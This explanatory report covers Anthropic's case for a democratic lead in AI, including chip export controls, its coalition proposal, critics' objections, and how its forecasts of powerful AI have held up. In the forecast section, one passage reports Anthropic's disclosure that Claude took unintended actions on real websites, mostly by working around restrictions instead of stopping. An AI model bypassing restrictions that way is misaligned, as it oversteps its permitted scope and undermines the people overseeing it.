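# Anthropic's strategy of a democratic lead in AI and its requests to governments

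## What is Anthropic asking for, and of whom?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. It believes that AI systems will soon be as capable as the best human experts, and that such systems will largely decide which states are powerful. It therefore thinks democracies should build them before China does and stay ahead afterwards. Since 2024, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have asked governments to act on this view. Most of their requests go to the US federal government. They ask it to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, test the most capable AI models, help protect those models from theft, speed up the building of power plants and data centers, and prepare for job losses. Other requests go to US states and allied governments. Since September 2026, Amodei has also been asking rival companies to slow down together with Anthropic.

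### The company and its chief executive

Amodei and other former staff of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. He started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field of AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on the risks of AI. His sister, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

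Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it listed its shares. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.

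Anthropic builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and also warns that such models could cause disasters, from cyberattacks and bioterrorism to humans losing control of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defends this as a middle way. He argues that refusing to build the technology would forfeit its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless, but that a careful company that also does well commercially can push its competitors to copy its precautions. One way to do this is through hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence on its competitors when it leads the field, and that its lead speeds the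 field up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race it warns about.

Anthropic's requests for tighter limits on Chinese competitors and more electricity for data centers would help its business as well as its stated aim of a democratic lead in AI. The compulsory testing it also asks for would take time and money from the company.

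### Powerful AI

Nearly every request rests on a forecast about what the company calls "powerful AI". Anthropic (2025) defined the term in a submission of March 6, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Powerful AI systems have these properties:

- They match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
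- They can use every interface open to a person doing digital work: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- They can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when they need it, as a capable employee would.
- They can act on the physical world through digital connections, by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

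Anthropic's shorthand for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" refers to scale, because a developer can run many copies of one model at once. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million copies, with ten million assigned to weapons research and another ten million to intelligence work. A system has to meet all the conditions together, so one that proves hard theorems but needs a person to restart it every hour would not qualify. In March 2025 the company thought that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, uses "transformative AI" for about the same level.

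### Compute, scaling and model weights

Compute is the computing power used for AI. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which work together in a data center. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the release price of Nvidia's H100 chip at $34,000 in 2022. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

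Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, a model processes enormous amounts of data while software adjusts the numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but millions of users and long unattended tasks together require a lot. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how capable a country's best model is and how many copies of it (the population of a "country of geniuses") can work at once.

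Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as more compute and data go into training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. Amodei says more than a decade of evidence supports the pattern, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan is known for early research on it. The pattern describes past results and may not continue, and a smooth curve of general performance does not by itself show when a model will acquire a particular skill. Anthropic uses scaling laws to argue both that powerful AI is near and that the side with more chips will get there first.

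Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The US Commerce Department defines them as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight", while Anthropic and most of its American rivals keep the weights of their best models secret. A competitor without the weights can still copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs.

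### Export controls and the chip supply chain

Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Commerce Department keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and a separate Entity List of foreign firms and people it considers a risk. A seller generally has to apply for a licence to ship a listed item to China or to supply a firm on the Entity List, such as Huawei.

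Much then depends on how officials review the application. Until January 2026, they reviewed requests to send certain high-performance AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant a seller could expect a refusal. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the rule that replaced this presumption on January 15 with case-by-case decisions under strict conditions. The chips still need a licence, but the control became much looser. This is why arguments over export policy so often concern review standards and exceptions that seem minor.

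Chips are suited to such controls because so few firms can make them. American companies, mainly Nvidia but also Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Nearly all of them rely on TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, to manufacture their designs. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds those. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI finds that the four big American designers took more than 90%, by value, of that memory and of the capacity for assembling it into finished chips in 2025. Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because of the controls, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips that year.

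A country that loses access to this chain must replace several near-monopolies at once. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they lack chips. Chips have to be physically shipped, so they cross borders less easily than talent and ideas do.

The United States does not own the whole chip supply chain, however, so it has used regulation and diplomacy to extend its controls abroad. In 2020 it used the foreign-produced direct product rule to cover any firm in the world that made chips for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment, and in 2024 it widened the rule further. The Biden administration also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their limits on chipmaking equipment, which China would need to manufacture its own advanced chips. The controls have since spread beyond hardware. In 2026,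 according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

### The American bodies that would have to act

Anthropic sent its March 2025 submission to OSTP, a White House office that was gathering comments for the AI Action Plan. The White House issued the plan, the Trump administration's statement of AI policy, that July.

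The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It writes the rules, keeps the Entity List, decides on licences and pursues violations. Because BIS can change its rules without a new law, it can grant a request about chips within weeks and later reverse it just as fast. In January 2025, for instance, BIS issued a rule on chip sales to most of the world that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration rescinded the rule in May.

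The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. CAISI works through agreements with developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release.

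Congress can put export rules into statute, pay for their enforcement and create powers that no agency yet has. Anthropic addressed its 2025 requests almost entirely to the executive branch, and many of them were for ways to get information, such as tests that officials could run, threat reports, and better statistics on AI and work. By June 2026 Amodei thought such measures were no longer enough. He wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal to give it that power. He also backed MATCH and OVERWATCH, two pending bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He worries that Congress may act too slowly, because it can take several years to pass a law and he expects powerful AI within one or two.

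State legislatures have been another audience. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices.

### The strategy in outline

Amodei and Anthropic argue that powerful AI is near, because models improve predictably with compute and AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. They expect it to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any state that has it, so they think it matters greatly whether democracies or authoritarian governments get it first. They believe that compute will decide this and that democracies control the supply for now. They therefore want governments to act at once on chips, model testing, security, energy and jobs, before democracies lose this advantage.

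The areas of action depend on one another. Anthropic warned in its submission that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole export control system, because the thief would get what the chips produced without needing the chips. Chips are useless without electricity. Testing shows governments what their own companies' models, and foreign ones, can do. Jobs matter too because Anthropic counts political stability during the economic transition as one of the fronts on which countries compete, so a state that handles mass unemployment badly could lose ground even with better models.

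Any step in this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. A reader may accept that powerful AI is near but doubt that chips determine who builds it first, or may think that racing to build it is the greater danger.

Anthropic's account of who should lead varies somewhat with the audience. In March 2025, it wrote to the Trump administration of American dominance over China. In June 2026, Amodei, writing for the public, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

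On September 12, 2026, Amodei added a request for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. This is in some tension with the other requests. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call. Amodei still wants the export controls kept in place, but he now also wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety.

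### The main documents

- **October 2024:** Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of powerful AI that also proposes an "entente" of democracies to secure the lead.
- **March 6, 2025:** Anthropic sends OSTP its recommendations for the AI Action Plan.
- **January 26, 2026:** Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, on AI's dangers, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends chiefly for its remedies.
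- **May 14, 2026:** Anthropic publishes *2028*, which contrasts a world with a wide American lead and one with China close behind.
- **June 2026:** Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside company proposals on model testing and job displacement.
- **September 12, 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan in three steps for slowing AI development.
- **November 2026:** Amodei publishes *Part 2* of that essay, with principles for federal legislation and a list of steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

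## Why does Anthropic want democracies to lead in AI?

Anthropic's political argument starts from the premise that powerful AI will not automatically favor democracy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that AI naturally tends to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to expect the same for peace and freedom. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and autocrats may gain more from it because it makes surveillance and propaganda much easier. He also recalled that US policymakers had expected free trade to liberalize China, but it did not.

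The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with powerful AI could defeat a state without it, or one that is a few years behind.
2. An autocracy with powerful AI could suppress dissent so thoroughly that its citizens could never overthrow it.
3. The countries that build the best AI will set the rules for how the world uses it.
4. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so rivals may find an early leader hard to catch.
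5. Democracies should therefore get there first and stay ahead.

### The entente strategy

Amodei's 2024 essay proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up its systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary advantage might be enough. The coalition would use it to gain military superiority (the stick) and would offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the US program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more states joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition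 and accepting the benefits. In the best case, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Under the strategy, democracies would also provide people in autocracies with AI services that dictators could not censor. Dissidents would have an adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed this as a peaceful way for the Chinese people to bring about reform themselves. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is unlikely to see it as peaceful, because foreign powers would first gain military superiority over China and then help its citizens to change their government.

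Others were making similar proposals. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Two of the four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, later commented on drafts of Amodei's June 2026 essay. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei and former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it had a chance to establish a historic advantage for America and "the free world".

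### Military power

In June 2026 Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of World War II. He reasoned that a government could put a very large number of model copies to military work at once. Anthropic adds that a government could within weeks deploy a model that is better at finding software flaws or coordinating drones. The company reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, for drone swarms and cyberattacks.

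In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect a weaker state. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that warn of a launch. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He accepts that defenses such as counter-drones are possible, but thinks they would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's.

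In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the military danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He also asks whether the lead is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures and whether it would survive the next model release. A higher benchmark score does not supply the minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units that drones require.

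Anthropic wants democracies to lead in the capability of the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the transition. It considers capability the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison, and Anthropic does not show that one or two years would also be decisive. In May 2026 it said the existing American lead was "at least several months".

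How directly a better AI model leads to military dominance depends greatly on the weapon. The link is direct for cyberattacks, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws is already most of the weapon. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used those flaws to break into computers. The link is much less direct for drones, which also have to be manufactured, so a country with somewhat weaker models but more factories might still win.

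Amodei expects AI to speed up drone design and manufacturing too, though how much is uncertain. He used to be more cautious about such effects. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit progress. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and nobody can catch up. If that happens, a lead of a few months would be worth far more than his 2024 view implied.

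Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair to Amodei. In the September 2026 passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei first warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, then says that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they kept control. But he assumes that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risk. If they fail, it will matter little that a democracy built the system first. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

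### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to be as cruel as the orders require. Amodei fears that powerful AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Software could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. AI companions that have collected years of information about a person could shape that person's opinions. An AI strategist, or "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler. Citizens would have no comparable AI. A balance of power between states would not help them, since rival blocs could each repress their own populations, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

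Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers could not achieve alone. This is good evidence that AI makes it easier to watch people, but weaker evidence for the forecast that a government could one day do without loyal police and soldiers.

The fear of automated repression also supports a democratic lead less directly than it seems. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, China does not get models similar to that year's best American ones until 2029 or 2030. A lead of that size would delay automated repression in China without preventing it, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. To help Chinese citizens, democracies would have to use the extra time, for example to bargain for concessions or spread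 uncensored information. Amodei also proposes an international taboo, under which the worst uses of AI for surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons could count as crimes against humanity.

### Who sets the rules

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for AI, and it wants elected governments to have that role. It describes a cycle in which better models make the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More partners mean a bigger market for American AI and a bigger coalition to set global norms, which strengthens the democratic lead.

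A country could have the best AI models and still not set the rules for AI if most people use another country's models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese laboratories as concentrating on efficiency and cheap deployment to make up for a shortage of chips and capital. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, argues that export controls may slow China for a while but cannot make developers around the world loyal to American technology. Anthropic has a similar worry. In its unfavorable scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries and run cheap Chinese models that are good enough for most customers. Anthropic therefore wants Washington to promote American AI abroad and restrict China's access to chips.

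### The ranking of threats

Amodei does not think that powerful AI would be safe in democratic hands, only that it would be safer there than with the CCP. In January 2026 Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power, judging them by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression:

1. **The CCP**, which governs the country closest to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
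2. **Democracies with advanced AI**, which could get around their own safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them.
3. **Non-democratic countries with large data centers**, whose governments could seize the machines and run models on them, although they could not build better ones.
4. **AI companies**, which have the models and the expertise, and in some cases millions of users to influence, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

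### The coalition proposal of June 2026

In June 2026 Amodei turned the entente into a more detailed proposal. He gave the coalition six principles:

- **Supply chain:** Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and together deny them to adversaries.
- **Risks:** Members coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence agencies work together against misuse.
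- **Benefits:** Members use trade and regulation to spread AI's gains, for example by aligning their procedures for approving new drugs.
- **Mutual defense:** Members make sure that they have enough AI-powered cyberdefenses, drones and manufacturing between them, and they share intelligence.
- **Repression:** Members reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- **Economy:** Members coordinate their support for workers, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

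The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and expand, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. Countries outside it would go without easier trade, joint defense, and chips, and Amodei wants staying out to become steadily less attractive. Even if some countries never joined, the coalition could "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed committed to repression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as Cold War logic.

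In 2024 the entente was supposed to scale quickly, but none of the six principles calls for speed, and by September 2026 Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. The conditions of entry also became stricter. In 2024 a country could receive the benefits by supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, whereas in 2026 it also had to limit its own use of AI. The proposal no longer mentions an "eternal 1991" and is about containing repressive regimes, without predicting that they will become democracies. Amodei had not given up that hope, though. In January he had raised the possibility that autocracy would become as unworkable in the age of AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. The central demand stayed the same, and in November 2026 Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

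### Good democracies and bad autocracies

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, and Amodei agrees that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. Whether other countries should fear a state, the essay argues, depends on how aggressive it is abroad. By that standard, it considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 11, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threats to seize Greenland.

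Anthropic's texts contain a partial reply. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, on the company's behalf, that the CCP wants to control the most critical technologies and does not seek coexistence. Anthropic adds that China hacks foreign governments and companies and exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. These actions harm people outside China but fall well short of conquest, and Anthropic does not compare them with America's record. Amodei could also answer that a state's past restraint proves little about how it would act if it suddenly gained overwhelming power, but this applies to the United States as well. He trusts democracies more because they normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. Those safeguards do much less to protect foreigners, the people Current Affairs is worried about.

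The magazine also says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before World War I, which turned a local conflict into a general one. It accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, another sees this as a threat, and both end up less safe. Bauschard gives an example from a 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. Both could be right, because a lead might deter China once democracies have it but provoke China while they are still building it. Amodei's coalition proposal does not discuss that risk of provocation.

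Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called his warning "fearmongering". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) attributed it to business motives. Anthropic may well have such motives, but they would not make the argument false. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wants everyone to have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu is more worried about companies than countries, and in practice a democratic lead would mean that a few American firms held the best models.

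Anthropic says it has no quarrel with the Chinese people. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep China from military dominance and did not want to deny it AI's benefits for science, medicine and the quality of life. This is hard to reconcile with the entente, which offers those same benefits as a reward for giving up the competition, and with a coalition meant to make the disadvantages of staying outside clear. China has much less incentive to join the coalition if it can have the benefits anyway, but if it can't, ordinary Chinese people will suffer for a decision that, as Amodei himself points out, they have no say in.

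## When did Anthropic expect powerful AI, and how has the forecast held up?

Anthropic has mostly expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, though it has sometimes called this only a possibility and sometimes predicted it outright. By early December 2026, AI had solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it did not yet match the best experts in most fields. The forecast had therefore not come true, though most of the period it covered remained.

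### The dates and their hedges

In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. Anthropic added a latest expected date in its February 2025 statement on the AI summit in Paris. The next month, it sent its submission to OSTP, which it summarized in a web post.

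| Date | Document | Expected arrival | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026 | Could take "much longer" |
| January 2025 | Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | 2026 or 2027 | "Possibly", but "almost certainly no later than 2030" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to OSTP | Late 2026 or 2027 | "Could emerge as soon as" |
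| March 2025 | Anthropic, web post | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | In 1–2 years | "Could also be considerably further out" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | By 2028 | "We expect" |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | After "a year or two" more of scaling | "Likely", if the scaling laws continue |

In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could emerge by those dates. In the web post announcing the submission, it wrote more firmly that it expected that powerful AI "will emerge" then. It credited this forecast to the 2024 essay, in which Amodei had allowed for a much longer wait. Anthropic was also firmer in the submission's introduction, where it told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

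Forecasts that use "could" and "possibly" are almost impossible to prove wrong. The end of the Trump administration and the year 2030 are better tests, because if they pass without powerful AI, Anthropic will clearly have been wrong. The earliest date has already slipped a little. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, about as far away as he had put it fifteen months earlier. He also saw a "very strong chance" that it would come within the next few years.

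### Why so soon?

Amodei's first reason is the record of scaling. In January 2026 he recalled that three years earlier, AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By then, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He reasoned that if AI kept improving at that rate, it would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, though he called this uncertain.

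Continuing the trend also requires ever larger inputs. In January 2025 Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A shortage of either could delay it. And "essentially everything" includes many kinds of work that no benchmark measures.

His second reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, so each model helps to build the next. In January 2026, Amodei thought models might be one or two years from building their successors on their own. If so, extending the old trend would predict too late a date.

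### How close was AI in December 2026?

How well the forecast has held up depends partly on the definition of powerful AI. In 2024 Amodei meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, able to write extremely good novels, better than the most capable humans at anything done through a computer, and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The four-part definition Anthropic gave the White House in 2025 is easier to meet, because AI only has to match Nobel Prize winners.

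The criterion of Nobel-level intellect is partly met, since AI has reached it in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how the number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size, as Andreas Maier described in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4". This had been one of the main open questions in theoretical computer science.

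The definition covers most disciplines, however, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Models have done worse on less clearly defined work. Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate its jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

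The forecast has largely been met on computer use. Fortune reported in December, in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse", that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

AI partly meets the condition of working alone for days. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for more than three and a half days, but on a problem whose answer a computer could check. Powerful AI is also meant to ask for clarification when it needs it, but AI's record on this is poor. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

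The forecast that AI would control physical equipment has also been only partly met. In November, Google DeepMind announced in "Gemini Robotics 2.5" that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept with models made for robots. General-purpose models are less reliable. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, found that the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid. Neither test involved laboratory equipment.

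### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence on Amodei's second reason is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the assessment.

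METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

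When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research.

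Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's result unsurprising but concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present separate METR evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and report that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

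Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the increase in three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If both used to contribute equally, for example, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
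2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labor therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace, and Cotra puts the increase needed today at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits, though people often misjudge their own productivity. More objective data shows that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree.

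Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI drives progress at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold in July. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended share-listing documents that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

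### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work. But according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

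Both assessments may be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google does, or Google may have been slower to see the change. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, was calling AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Still, Google's October finding is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

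### What outside forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. They thought this was the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

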